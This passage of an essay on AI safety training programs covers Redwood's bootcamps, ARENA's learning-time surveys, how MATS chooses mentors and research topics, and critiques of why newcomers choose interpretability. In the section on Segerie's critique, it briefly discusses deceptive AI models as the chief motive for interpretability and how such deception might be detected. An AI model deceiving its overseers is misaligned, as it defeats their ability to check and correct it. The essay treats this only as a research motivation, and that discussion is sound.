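Redwood Research had tried to teach at scale before most of these materials existed. Its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, or MLAB, taught general machine learning skills to people who wanted to work on alignment. The first round, in January 2022, had 28 participants, and Redwood was satisfied enough to plan another for that August. The announcement, *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for alignment bootcamp*, offered about 40 places, with housing, travel and food paid. It reported that participants had rated the first round highly and that several were already working full time on alignment. They might have done so without the course. When ARENA drew on MLAB for its own curriculum, it kept the emphasis on exercises over lectures.

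That winter Redwood went further with REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment. Participants received a week of MLAB-style training, then researched how small language models produce particular behaviors, supervised by Redwood's staff. They needed Python and linear algebra but no interpretability experience. Redwood told applicants that controlled experiments were relatively easy in this field and that people knew relatively little about the structures inside networks. A newcomer therefore had a realistic chance of finding something new.

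Many people were producing explanations at once, and someone had to judge which were right. Redwood hoped to do this with causal scrubbing, a method its researchers had recently developed. An explanation of a model's behavior implies that some of the model's internal activity should not affect that behavior. Causal scrubbing replaces that activity with activity from other inputs and measures how much of the behavior remains. If much of it disappears, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If the behavior remains, that supports the explanation but does not prove it correct.

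Buck Shlegeris, one of the organizers, had doubts even before REMIX began. Researchers had picked behaviors like the Mary and John task because they expected them to be easy to explain. When Redwood studied a less convenient behavior, how a model chooses between "is" and "was", it found many small effects and no simple rule. Shlegeris still thought the research was worth the money, but admitted that training people and learning to manage large projects were also reasons to run REMIX.

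The doubts grew during the program. Shlegeris remembers being in the empty classroom during a week's break, in about December 2022, and wondering whether mechanistic interpretability made sense. By then Redwood had applied causal scrubbing to a number of existing explanations, and the scores were unimpressive. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, researchers can easily show that a mechanism contributes to a behavior and then mistake it for the whole explanation. Looking back, they agreed that Redwood should probably not have done interpretability at all. Shlegeris also said that once they had chosen it, they should have worked more like biologists with the first microscope, looking at whatever seemed interesting and reporting it.

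This verdict concerns Redwood's research strategy and does not show that the participants learned little. But while the three-second experiment takes a student little effort, experienced researchers needed months to reach a sound judgment of what it meant, and they ended up disappointed. A program that counts only the effort of running experiments will underestimate how much it takes to teach interpretability.

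### ARENA's estimates of learning time

ARENA asks its participants how many weeks they would have needed to learn each week's material alone, to the same standard. These were the average answers at its three latest courses with full figures:

| Course | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 6.0, September 2025 | 3.5 weeks | 3.3 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| ARENA 7.0, January 2026 | 3.2 weeks | 3.0 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
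| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 2.4 weeks | 3.3 weeks | 1.3 weeks |

Interpretability took about twice as long to learn as evaluations in each course, and slightly longer than reinforcement learning in the first two. After the September 2025 course, ARENA's organizers called the interpretability week the most technically demanding part of the curriculum.

Participants also rate their skills out of 10 before and after the course. In summer 2026 the average rose from 3.7 to about 6.4 in interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. Evaluations had the largest gain in all four courses from ARENA 5.0 onward, and interpretability had the smallest in three of them.

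Interpretability fares better on more specific questions. In summer 2026, confidence in identifying a circuit rose from 4.3 to 7.9, while confidence in designing an evaluation rose from 5.0 to 8.1 and confidence in building a standard reinforcement learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9. People may leave the interpretability week able to do the exercises but more aware of how much they have left to learn, which would hold down their rating for the subject as a whole.

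All of these measurements are weak. Nobody observed the participants learning alone, and in a group of 26, one person who answered ten weeks instead of two would raise the average by 0.3. The participants also change from course to course. In September 2025, some said the ratings missed part of their progress because they had not known at the start how much they did not know. ARENA later asked participants to judge their first ratings in hindsight. Most of the summer 2026 group thought them broadly accurate, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves.

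The interpretability estimate fell from 3.5 weeks to 2.4 in under a year, partly, perhaps, because the week had too much material. In summer 2026, after ARENA had added new interpretability topics, some participants reported getting only about halfway through that week's material. People who had covered less would presumably need less time to learn the same amount alone. Better AI assistants are a less convincing explanation, because they should also help with reinforcement learning, and the estimate for that did not fall.

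Newcomers can finish a first interpretability project, with a real result, long before they master ARENA's week on the subject. That week runs from building a transformer to sparse autoencoders and several newer techniques, and the patching exercise needs only a fraction of that material. The estimates are therefore evidence against interpretability being easy to learn, but they provide little evidence about how quickly someone can start.

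### After coding agents

By 2026 AI coding agents had removed most of interpretability's advantage in software. Clark reports that Epoch and METR estimated a person would need between 2 and 17 weeks for the MirrorCode task that Claude Opus 4.7 solved for $251. With such an agent, a newcomer can avoid weeks of programming without a purpose-built library, and the agent can write a reinforcement learning setup or a set of evaluations just as easily as interpretability code. Agentic coding was among the topics that ARENA's summer 2026 participants most often asked the course to add.

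Agents may also make the necessary background knowledge easier to acquire. Nanda's guide recommends that beginners use language models as tutors throughout, and suggests a $20 monthly subscription. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* would have applicants learn the existing material before they arrive, then spend four weeks on short research projects, each on a different theme. Part of the reasoning is that teaching assistants add less as language models get better at explaining. So far, ARENA's surveys do not show much of an effect. Participants in ARENA 5.0 estimated that learning the whole curriculum alone would take 9.3 weeks. Later estimates were 10.8, 9.4 and, in summer 2026, 9.6 weeks. One participant in the latest group said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, which a better tutor might not provide.

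Interpretability still needs less compute than reinforcement learning, and coding agents may have made this advantage more important. Suppose two experiments each take three hours to program, but one runs in three seconds and the other has to train a model for six hours. The first takes about three hours in total and the second takes nine. If an agent cuts the programming to ten minutes, the first takes about ten minutes and the second still takes more than six hours, so the quick experiment goes from three times as fast to 37 times as fast. Researchers can partly make up for slow training by running several jobs overnight, but they have to pay for the extra machines.

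A short evaluation also runs in minutes, so interpretability has no speed advantage over evaluations. Anyone can also evaluate the newest commercial models by paying for access. Interpretability requires a model's internals, so outsiders have to use models whose developers have published them, and only the small ones are cheap to run. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and would fill eleven of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that data centers use. Researchers without that hardware can use a free service called nnsight to experiment on large models, but only the ones it hosts.

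Agents have helped least with the problem that troubled Redwood. They can run the 144 patches and write a fluent account of what each head does, but a beginner may not be able to tell whether the account is right. Nanda advises newcomers to treat every research result as false until proven otherwise, and to be most suspicious of exciting ones.

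## How the supply of mentors sets the mix of research topics

A newcomer can run a patching experiment alone but needs an experienced researcher to judge the result, and mentored fellowships exist to provide one. MATS chooses its mentors first, so their research topics limit what its scholars can work on, regardless of what applicants would prefer.

### How MATS filled a cohort

In winter 2023–24, when 44 percent of scholars worked on interpretability, MATS filled its places in this order:

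1. Researchers who wanted to mentor sent in an expression of interest, and MATS's leadership chose among them.
2. MATS raised the money. Funders' enthusiasm for the mentors partly determined the budget, and the budget determined how many scholars MATS could take.
3. MATS divided the places, which it calls slots, among the mentors, up to the maximum each was willing to take.
4. Candidates applied to work under a particular mentor, and MATS told them that this mentor would review their application.
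5. Each scholar settled on a project. Mentors most often shaped the scholar's research, though some assigned a topic or offered a list.

The fourth step sorted people by subject as well as ability. One mentor, David Dalrymple, asked applicants for their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and chance. Nanda asked them to spend about ten hours on an open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Jessica Rumbelow asked what they could learn about a model's training data from its answers alone. Someone who did well on one of these tasks would not necessarily have done well on the others. People could apply to several mentors, but this took time. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes spending 31 hours on applications for summer 2024 and having nine interviews in one week, although most people probably spent less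 time.

MATS considered six things about each prospective mentor:

- how much the person's research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk from AI if MATS gave it more support;
- what experts MATS trusted thought of the person and the agenda;
- how much the field might learn from trying the agenda, including whether it could change how people approach the problem;
- the person's experience in research and mentoring;
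- what the person would do without MATS's support;
- how supporting the person would affect ideas and talent across AI safety.

The last of these criteria reflected MATS's worry about steering the whole field. MATS also recognized that a mentor's value depends on who else it has chosen, since a fifth mentor with one agenda adds less than the first. It still wanted a varied set of bets, as it had in 2022. But having the right criterion did not prevent a concentration in mechanistic interpretability. MATS planned one program at a time, and it judged the topic over-represented only when it looked back on the winter cohort.

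Limited funding made slots scarce that winter. Most mentors got fewer scholars than they had asked for, and MATS tried to place each additional scholar where that person would add the most value. It might give an experienced mentor a fourth scholar before giving a less experienced mentor a first, but give a new mentor a first scholar before giving an experienced mentor an eighth. The rule did not depend on the subject of the research, so a popular and experienced mentor could build a large stream in one subject without MATS deciding that the subject deserved a large share.

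### What mentoring costs the mentor

In MATS's survey of its winter mentors, 74 percent of respondents said that mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing outside the program. The other 26 percent would have spent some of that time on projects they had to set aside. Ninety-five percent said that taking one more scholar would slow their own work, and a fifth said it would take time from the scholars they already had.

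Many mentors expected MATS to advance their own research agenda, but far fewer reported afterwards that it had. MATS attributed the gap to first-time mentors' high hopes for a program of only ten weeks. More mentors than expected said they had helped new researchers and gained mentoring experience. One thought that, because of the program, they could supervise more people three to six months sooner.

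Many people still want to mentor. MATS received 87 mentor applications for winter 2024–25, from people who together wanted 223 scholars for a cohort of about 80. It received 115 for summer 2025 and 275 for what was apparently the summer 2026 round. Completed applications from would-be fellows also grew, from 878 for winter 2024–25 to 2,210 for summer 2026, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of an unsigned set of analyses of MATS's selection data. There were about ten fellow applicants for every mentor applicant in the earlier program and eight in the later one. MATS has had to turn away a growing number of willing mentors, which gives its own choices more influence over the mix of research.

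### The experts who choose the mentors

Ryan Kidd chose the mentors for the first full-scale MATS cohort in 2022. In an interview with the podcast host Jacob Haimes, he recalled mostly picking researchers whose writing had influenced him or who spent time at the Berkeley office where he worked. When MATS got funding for 60 people, he decided that choosing mentors this way was an arbitrary way to determine the future of AI safety. He was particularly concerned about founder effects, the lasting influence of whichever research directions a young field emphasizes first.

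Kidd told Haimes that he had tried to work out how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions, and had then assembled a committee of the kind of experts it would consult. The funder liked the system and gave MATS more money over time. Haimes called this a red flag because it sounded as if MATS chose mentors to bring in grants. Kidd denied it. He said that the funder had discussed research topics with MATS much more in the early days, but that for at least two and a half years MATS had chosen mentors without consulting it. He thought other funders had been more selective about topics because they were looking for gaps that Coefficient Giving had left.

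If Kidd is right, the largest funder's view of the field could affect the mix of research even if nobody there asks for a particular subject, because both organizations rely on similar experts. His account does not show that those experts favored interpretability. It is also unclear how formal the committee was at first, because Kidd said it existed from the very beginning, but in 2024 MATS listed an advisory board among its plans for future programs. In winter 2023–24, expert opinion was one of six things MATS's leadership considered.

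The process for winter 2024–25 is better documented. MATS described it as a "chain of trust": MATS picks advisors, advisors help pick mentors, and mentors pick scholars, who often pick their own projects. MATS listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The advisors scored mentor applicants from 1 to 10, focusing on subjects they knew, and the median applicant had four reviewers. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its sample of advisors was biased.

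Half of the 12 advisors worked on interpretability, the same number as worked on control and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model or its safeguards fail). One reader objected that such totals did not let outsiders check MATS's judgment. MATS later named ten of the 12, including Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who had both mentored interpretability streams. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves.

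An advisory group with so many interpretability researchers might have favored its own subject. The results went the other way:

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

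(AI agency here means research on goal-directed systems, how they interact and how to align them with one another. The tracks add up to 86 applicants, one short of MATS's total.)

Interpretability had the most prospective mentors and the lowest acceptance rate. MATS had already decided to take fewer interpretability mentors, so the low rate may reflect that policy, the advisors' scores or both. Average scores by track would show how much each contributed, but MATS did not publish them.

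The allocation of scholar slots then partly restored interpretability's share. Interpretability had 18 percent of the accepted mentors but 23 percent of the scholars, because its mentors averaged 2.6 scholars each, compared with 1.3 for governance mentors. A program can cut the number of mentors in a subject and still train many people in it if the remaining mentors each take several scholars.

Kidd told Haimes that MATS used 30 advisors for the round with 275 mentor applicants. It accepted roughly the top 10 percent outright and rejected the bottom 40 percent. For the rest, it considered how past fellows and staff had rated returning mentors, and gave extra weight to a list of research agendas it thought deserved a boost. Kidd said MATS rejected about 80 percent of applicants overall. That would leave about 55 mentors, fewer than the 100 MATS announced for summer 2026, so the larger figure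 may include people who joined through shared streams.

### Neel Nanda's stream

One mentor can noticeably change the composition of a cohort this small. In winter 2023–24, about 28 of the 63 scholars worked on interpretability. Excluding Nanda's ten scholars, about 18 of the remaining 53 did, or 34 percent. This estimate assumes that Kidd's percentage covered all 63 scholars and that he counted all ten of Nanda's under interpretability. MATS would probably have given Nanda's slots to other mentors, and if all ten had gone to other subjects, interpretability's share would have been 18 of 63, or 29 percent.

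Nanda's stream explains much of interpretability's lead. But interpretability would still have been the largest subject in either case, unless nearly all ten slots had gone to the next-largest group, which had about 11 people.

Nanda chooses scholars in two stages. For the program that began in January 2026, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a report. He planned to admit the best 32 or so to a paid five-week online course, with three weeks of part-time reading, talks and projects lasting a few days each, then a two-week full-time research sprint in pairs. He would keep about eight, mainly based on the sprint. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (DMANET, 2025), a call for his summer 2026 stream forwarded to a mailing list, again offered the online stage to about 32 people.

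Working in pairs makes a large stream easier to run. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, so eight scholars need six hours of scheduled meetings a week, not counting messages and comments on drafts. The median scholar in winter 2023–24 estimated that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, which would come to 16 hours for eight scholars.

The online stage also supplies participants to other streams. In summer 2025, five participants whom Nanda did not keep found other mentors at MATS, and he helped eight to ten more write papers based on their sprints. Arthur Conmy, who mentors another interpretability stream, will interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda does not take, according to Conmy's MATS page. Mentors who recruit from this group get people with five weeks of interpretability training that other MATS applicants have not had.

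Nanda still judges applicants largely independently of MATS. Summer 2026 was the first cohort in which MATS reviewed applications centrally before the streams did, and MATS (2026) describes Nanda's process as running in parallel. In MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 14 of the 23 people who came through Nanda's route fell below the central cutoff, but eight of those 14 were on at least one stream's ranking of people it wanted. These are too few cases to show whose judgment was better.

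MATS's *Summer 2026* puts the number of Nanda's past scholars at about 60. In its call for the same program, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years. If all 60 are among them, Nanda alone supervised about 13 percent of everyone who had gone through MATS.

### Alumni who become mentors

Some fellows, including Rumbelow, return as mentors, and they usually bring a research agenda. Conmy was one of Nanda's scholars, then worked for him at Google DeepMind, where he led an applied interpretability team. He is now at Anthropic, and MATS describes his stream as testing whether interpretability techniques help with practical safety problems.

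Alex Cloud went from fellow to mentor in a single round. Turner supervised him in summer 2024 and made him co-mentor of the same stream from the following winter. (MATS lists Cloud's gradient routing project under winter 2023–24, but Turner's page puts him in the summer cohort.) Joseph Bloom took interpretability into a different program. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, he was one of Nanda's scholars in winter 2023–24 and later mentored at LASR Labs. He used to maintain TransformerLens and now heads model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

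Program alumni can also help select mentors. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an alumnus and mentor according to MATS, was one of the advisors who rated prospective mentors for winter 2024–25.

Large streams benefit most from this process. Suppose, for illustration, that one scholar in ten eventually becomes a mentor. A mentor with ten scholars per cohort would produce a new mentor every cohort, while one with two scholars would need five cohorts. If the new mentors kept the subject they had learned, subjects with larger streams would gain mentors faster. MATS would need to compare alumni mentors' subjects with those of their original streams to measure the effect.

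Mentor selection and changes in researchers' interests both limit this loop. Alumni must still be selected as mentors, and interpretability had the lowest acceptance rate in winter 2024–25. Researchers also change direction. Cloud's best-known paper since gradient routing is on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data, and Nanda's stream now accepts projects that don't study model internals.

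### Supply or demand

When a reader asked in 2024 why MATS still had so many interpretability mentors, Kidd pointed partly to demand. Interpretability had attracted the most interest among both the 1,331 applicants to the next two programs and 54 potential mentors. On this view, MATS was responding to demand, though it was already offering somewhat less interpretability than before.

The commenter who worked in AI policy thought MATS's own choices had shaped the applicants' interests. All 1,331 had chosen to apply to a program already known for technical research, and people who wanted to work on policy could apply to other fellowships.

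Kidd replied that MATS had tried to broaden the choice. For summer 2023 it had approached seven governance and strategy researchers, and only one wanted to mentor. Another attempt that winter had little success. For the next two programs MATS contacted 25 people and heard from seven more who were interested, and it had four governance mentors for summer 2024. This is good evidence that MATS could not freely choose its mix of topics. But it concerns governance, and does little to explain why interpretability had so many more scholars than evaluations or oversight, for which MATS had mentors available.

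The winter 2024–25 figures give the commenter's argument more support. Interpretability was the most common field among prospective mentors, but MATS accepted fewer mentors in it than in either oversight or evaluations. The share of scholars in interpretability was 23 percent, about half the share a year earlier. Applicants' interests may have changed too, but their interest in interpretability is unlikely to have halved in a year, so MATS's choices probably caused most of the drop. If MATS could reduce the share this quickly, it must have had some control over it before.

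Applications for summer 2026 suggest that many newcomers are flexible. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, from the same unsigned set, counts 604 people who applied to at least one of eight interpretability streams, 699 who applied to at least one of 11 on dangerous-capability evaluations, and 627 who applied to at least one of 13 on control and oversight. Only 1,059 people had reached that stage, so they applied in at least 1.8 of these three areas on average. The figures leave out Nanda's stream, and they depend on how many streams each area had.

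Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, only 40 (37 percent) joined the stream they had ranked first, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. Another 26 joined their second or third choice. The other 42 joined a stream they had ranked lower or had not listed, often because they had submitted no list. People may have ranked several streams on the same subject, in which case missing their first choice would not have changed their research topic.

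More people may also have wanted to do interpretability than MATS had room for. Interpretability streams ranked 6.8 percent of their applicants as candidates they wanted, compared with 8.6 percent for capability evaluations and 9.4 percent for control and oversight. If people had applied for interpretability only because MATS offered so much of it, there would be no particular reason for it to be the hardest of the three to enter. However, the interpretability streams put unusual weight on mathematical skill, so they may have found a smaller share of applicants suitable.

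MATS has published the subjects of the mentors it accepted for winter 2023–24. Comparing them with the subjects of those it turned down would show whether MATS favored interpretability or accepted roughly the same mix of subjects as it received. It would also help to ask newcomers, including people who never apply to MATS, about their interests before they see a list of mentors. Their answers would still reflect mentors' influence, since many newcomers first learn about the field from tutorials and problem lists that Nanda wrote.

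The most useful study would track people who wanted to work on interpretability but ended up in another stream. If most of them returned to interpretability after the program, their interest didn't depend on what MATS had offered them. If most stayed with the subject of their stream, then choosing mentors means choosing what the next group of researchers will work on. In Nanda's experience, scholars often, but not always, stay in the field of their fellowship.

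## The complaint that newcomers choose interpretability for its intellectual appeal

Some critics think interpretability attracts newcomers for the wrong reason: it fascinates them, and few ask how much it would reduce the danger from AI. This complaint combines three claims:

- Newcomers choose interpretability largely because it is interesting and suits a background in mathematics or machine learning.
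- People who choose a topic this way often miss the one where they would do the most good.
- Training programs could get newcomers to choose better.

The complaint is a reason to change the programs only if newcomers do choose interpretability for its intellectual appeal, choosing this way does not lead them to useful work, and the programs can improve the choice.

### Why newcomers choose interpretability

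Charbel-Raphaël Segerie uses himself as an example in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the critique in which he counted ARENA's capstone projects. He wanted to use his background in mathematics and machine learning, and settled on interpretability "without asking too many questions." He then taught it to others. After he gave a talk on the ways AI could go wrong and then on interpretability, someone told him they didn't understand the point of doing interpretability. He opens the essay with that remark because he found it hard to answer.

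Segerie saw some value in the subject's appeal. Outreach was the best he could find among the claimed benefits of interpretability, because the subject draws technical people into AI safety. He compared it to a honeypot. He thought most of these people would then do better to work on something else, unless they were unusually well suited to interpretability.

More than a year later, Segerie wrote in a review of his own essay that rough introductions to interpretability engaged his students more than carefully prepared sessions on risks and solutions. He admitted, with some shame, that he schedules interpretability early in his seminar to catch their attention. In a comment at Transformer, an AI newsletter, an organizer of AI Safety Camp recalled supporting mechanistic interpretability teams, which began joining the camp in larger numbers in 2021, because the work looked like cool research.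 The organizer wrote that it "nerdsniped many," meaning that it drew in technical people with a puzzle they could not resist.

These accounts are suggestive, but Segerie has first-hand knowledge only of his own motives. Both writers had also become critics of the field by the time they wrote, and people who have given up a subject may remember their reasons for choosing it as worse than they were.

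A vote at ARENA shows more directly what newcomers enjoy. In summer 2026 ARENA asked its 26 participants for their favorite part of the curriculum. Interpretability got nine votes, reinforcement learning eight, the fundamentals of neural networks five, the capstone projects and careers week three, and evaluations one.

If participants liked interpretability and evaluations equally, ten votes would split 9 to 1 or more unevenly only about 2 percent of the time, so the gap between them is probably real. Interpretability leads reinforcement learning by only one vote, yet critics do not complain that newcomers are crowding into reinforcement learning. This suggests that enjoyment alone does not determine what people work on.

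The vote also partly reflects the quality of the teaching. Participants often found the evaluations exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks. Participants build a transformer in the interpretability week, and one called that material among the best in the course. Better exercises on evaluations might have changed several votes without changing anyone's opinion of the research.

Even if a large majority of newcomers chose interpretability, that would not show why they chose it. Someone can pick it because they expect it to reduce risk and also enjoy it, or come to enjoy it only after getting good at it. Quick results could explain both the enjoyment and the choice, since they make a subject pleasant to learn and let a beginner contribute. A commenter on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* thinks interpretability is popular because researchers can make progress, define their projects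 clearly and soon find out whether they are right. The commenter describes most of the other directions that could help with very advanced AI as "utterly soul grinding to work on." A newcomer who avoids those directions may be self-indulgent, or may have correctly judged that they would make no progress.

Some newcomers may choose interpretability to get hired, rather than for its intellectual appeal or its impact. Before a career fair at MATS in winter 2023–24, 23 scholars said which organizations they wanted to meet, and the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the comments on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Ryan Kidd explained that these companies had leading teams in the subjects most scholars were already studying. A commenter suspected that people also took up the companies' kind of research because they wanted to work there.

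Mentors' ratings of the same cohort count against the harshest version of the complaint, that newcomers come for the puzzles and care little about the danger. Kidd reported that mentors rated the median scholar 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing risk from AI, and rated 85 percent at 6 or more. A score of 5 described someone who might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. If the ratings covered all 63 scholars, about nine scored 5 or less. Even if all nine were among the 28 or so who worked on interpretability, about two-thirds of that group would still have scored at least 6.

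But people can care deeply about AI risk and still choose among safety topics by taste. The raters were not neutral either. One reader objected that many mentors worked at the big AI companies, or closely with them, and so were poor judges of scholars who wanted to do the same. Interpretability mentors are also unlikely to rate scholars lower for choosing interpretability. A better test would be to ask applicants which topic they would most enjoy and which they think is most useful, then see which one they apply for.

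### The streetlight argument

Critics of such choices often cite an old joke about a drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight, although he lost them in the park, because the streetlight is where he can see. John Wentworth, one of the first MATS mentors, applies the joke to AI safety in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that most people in the field work on problems where progress is easy and neglect the ones that could decide whether humanity survives.

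Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers entering a program such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI models. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

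Suppose 50 newcomers start out like Alice and 50 like Bob, and 20 percent of the Alices and 80 percent of the Bobs continue. Ten Alices and 40 Bobs remain, so four-fifths of the group now work on easy problems, up from half. This can happen even if nobody chooses a topic for its intellectual appeal, so the streetlight argument does not depend on newcomers having bad motives.

Wentworth's other explanation is closer to the critics' complaint. His hypothetical researcher Carol also starts on eliciting latent knowledge, and notices that someone or something could tamper with the sensors that people rely on, which would hide the worst failures. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without trustworthy sensors, but she sees no way to begin, flinches, and returns to an easier problem. Afterwards she justifies this, for example by saying that the easier version will still be useful.

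Carol's story is plausible but hard to test. Wentworth admits that he is speculating about what other researchers are thinking, and apologizes to them for it. He says that someone who is flinching from a hard problem will always find another rationalization. If that is right, a researcher with a good argument for working on an easier problem looks the same as one with an excuse.

Neither story shows that the easy problems are the wrong ones. Wentworth concedes this about the selection model. He assumes that the field is mostly looking in the wrong place and refers readers to earlier essays for the argument. His example of easy work is debate, which belongs to scalable oversight rather than interpretability. If he is right, a program that moves scholars from interpretability to oversight may only be moving them from one set of easy problems to another.

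One later reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible attention to tractability, meaning how much progress a given effort is likely to bring. The disagreement is easier to see with a rough formula:

expected impact = importance of the problem × chance that this person makes progress on it

Suppose a hard problem is 20 times as important as an easy one, and a newcomer has a 30 percent chance of progress on the easy one. If the easy problem's importance is set to 1, working on it has an expected value of 0.3. The hard problem's expected value is 0.2 if the newcomer's chance of progress is 1 percent, and 0.4 if it is 2 percent. Nobody can estimate a newcomer's chances precisely enough to tell those two cases apart. Visible progress on a problem is evidence about the chance of success, but it is weak evidence of the problem's importance.

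In his essay on the importance of interpretability itself, Segerie went through Neel Nanda's list of 20 possible benefits and disagreed with most of them. He argued that some other method would probably work better for almost any practical goal.

His main example was deception, which he considered the chief reason to do interpretability research. Evan Hubinger, another early MATS mentor, had described eight levels of progress in interpretability, of which only the top two offered a way to deal with deceptive models. Segerie thought the field had reached level two. He also doubted that finding a worrying feature would reveal much. A part of a network that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting danger. The Mary and John circuit explains why GPT-2 small ranks one name above the other, but not why those two names are the candidates.

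Segerie expected that if a company discovered deception in its model, it would probably do so with ordinary prompts. He wanted more people to work on attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, tests for dangerous capabilities, and technical questions in AI governance.

### Ngo's reply and Segerie's second thoughts

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. He thought interpretability was clearly the most promising route to a more principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to pursue it.

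Ngo also thought that, when choosing their work, alignment researchers spent too much time reasoning backward from the outcome they want and too little looking for questions that give useful feedback now. If he is right, fascination may be a fairly good guide for newcomers, because it can lead them to surprising results they can investigate at once.

One of Segerie's predictions soon illustrated Ngo's point. Segerie doubted that people could gain radically new knowledge by studying a network's internals. He cited research on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, that had found only concepts people already knew. That same year, Schut and colleagues identified new concepts inside AlphaZero and helped skilled players learn them. Segerie later called this a very cool paper, although he expected future AI systems to teach people such things directly.

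A Stanford researcher claims more broadly in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that all major innovations have come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. One example is the attention mechanism in transformers, where years of study led to many improvements. But the researcher counts informal, intuitive analysis as interpretability, and improving a network does not necessarily make it safer.

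Historical examples are also biased toward research that succeeded, because people remember Galileo and forget the curious investigators who found nothing useful. Ngo's reply could be used to defend almost any basic research on neural networks, so it doesn't establish how many people should work on interpretability. Ngo conceded that, judging by Segerie's numbers, junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. This is consistent with his defense of the field, since a field can be valuable without needing more researchers. His concession depends on Segerie's counts, though, which are weak evidence of what newcomers go on to do.

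In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between Nanda and several skeptics, one skeptic says it is fine, and maybe great, for many researchers not to think at all about their theory of impact (how their work would reduce the risk from AI), as long as some people do. But the skeptic wants every line of research to have either a clear argument that it will eventually be useful or regular checks against reality, such as steadily better results on a useful task. By this standard, a scholar who simply loves the work may be doing no harm if the mentor has thought carefully about its purpose.

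In his review, Segerie took back part of his case. He was surprised by how well sparse autoencoders worked, and decided he had been too confident that attempts to list all of a model's features were bound to fail. He wrote that he should have been more charitable about the value of understanding how models work, which is close to what Ngo had argued. He also withdrew his claim that interpretability research would become too dangerous to publish, which is part of the separate argument about capabilities.

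He stood by his view of what the field should prioritize, and was more than 90 percent confident that newcomers should spread out across more topics. He still could not name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat older methods at a practical task outside toy models, though he noted with interest one company's claim to have done this with sparse autoencoders. By then he had co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, and was very confident that this did more to reduce risk than his earlier work.

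Segerie had taught interpretability and studied the arguments for it at length, but he changed his mind about several of its prospects in little more than a year. A newcomer a few weeks into the subject is unlikely to estimate its impact more accurately. People who try to choose by expected impact will therefore often misjudge it, which makes their approach less of an improvement on choosing by interest.

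### A bad reason and a bad choice

Suppose a mathematics graduate attends a bootcamp, loves the interpretability week, and applies only to interpretability streams. She wants to reduce the risk from AI, but never compares interpretability with anything else. This is a poor way to choose, though interpretability may still be a good choice, depending on facts she has not looked into.

Suppose an average newcomer does 8 units of good a year in interpretability and 10 in evaluations. If Maya would be average at both, she does 2 fewer units a year by choosing interpretability. But people often do better work when they enjoy it. If her enthusiasm makes her 50 percent more productive than average in interpretability, while she would be only average in evaluations, she does 12 units a year and interpretability is the better choice. She breaks even if she is 25 percent more productive, since 8 × 1.25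 = 10. Segerie allows for people like her by making an exception for those with a strong comparative advantage.

Maya's reason for choosing interpretability matters when the facts change. Suppose disappointing results cut the value of average work in interpretability from 8 units to 4. Even with her advantage, she now does only 6 units a year, while she could still do 10 in evaluations. Someone who chose interpretability for its impact would be watching for such results and would think about moving. Maya has no particular reason to watch for them, because she enjoys the work as much as ever.

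A program learns little about a scholar's judgment from their research topic alone. It would learn more by asking what evidence would persuade them to change it.

### Whether programs can improve the choice

Programs can change what people work on. MATS roughly halved interpretability's share of its scholars in a year, largely by accepting a different mix of mentors. But a scholar can end up in a different stream without thinking any harder about impact.

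MATS has also tried to improve scholars' reasoning. Alumni who reviewed the summer 2023 cohort told MATS that scholars were much better at writing concrete research plans than at explaining how the research would reduce risk. The following winter, MATS required every scholar to submit a research plan halfway through the ten-week program. Ten alumni graded the plans out of 100:

| Part of the plan | Points available | Median score |
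|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong with AI | 20 | 15 |
| How the research would help (theory of impact) | 40 | 32 |
| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | 32 |

The median total was 76. Scholars did as well on theory of impact as on their practical plans, so the weakness reviewers had noticed in the summer was no longer visible. These scholars were a different group from the summer's, and they may also have learned to reason better or learned what the graders wanted.

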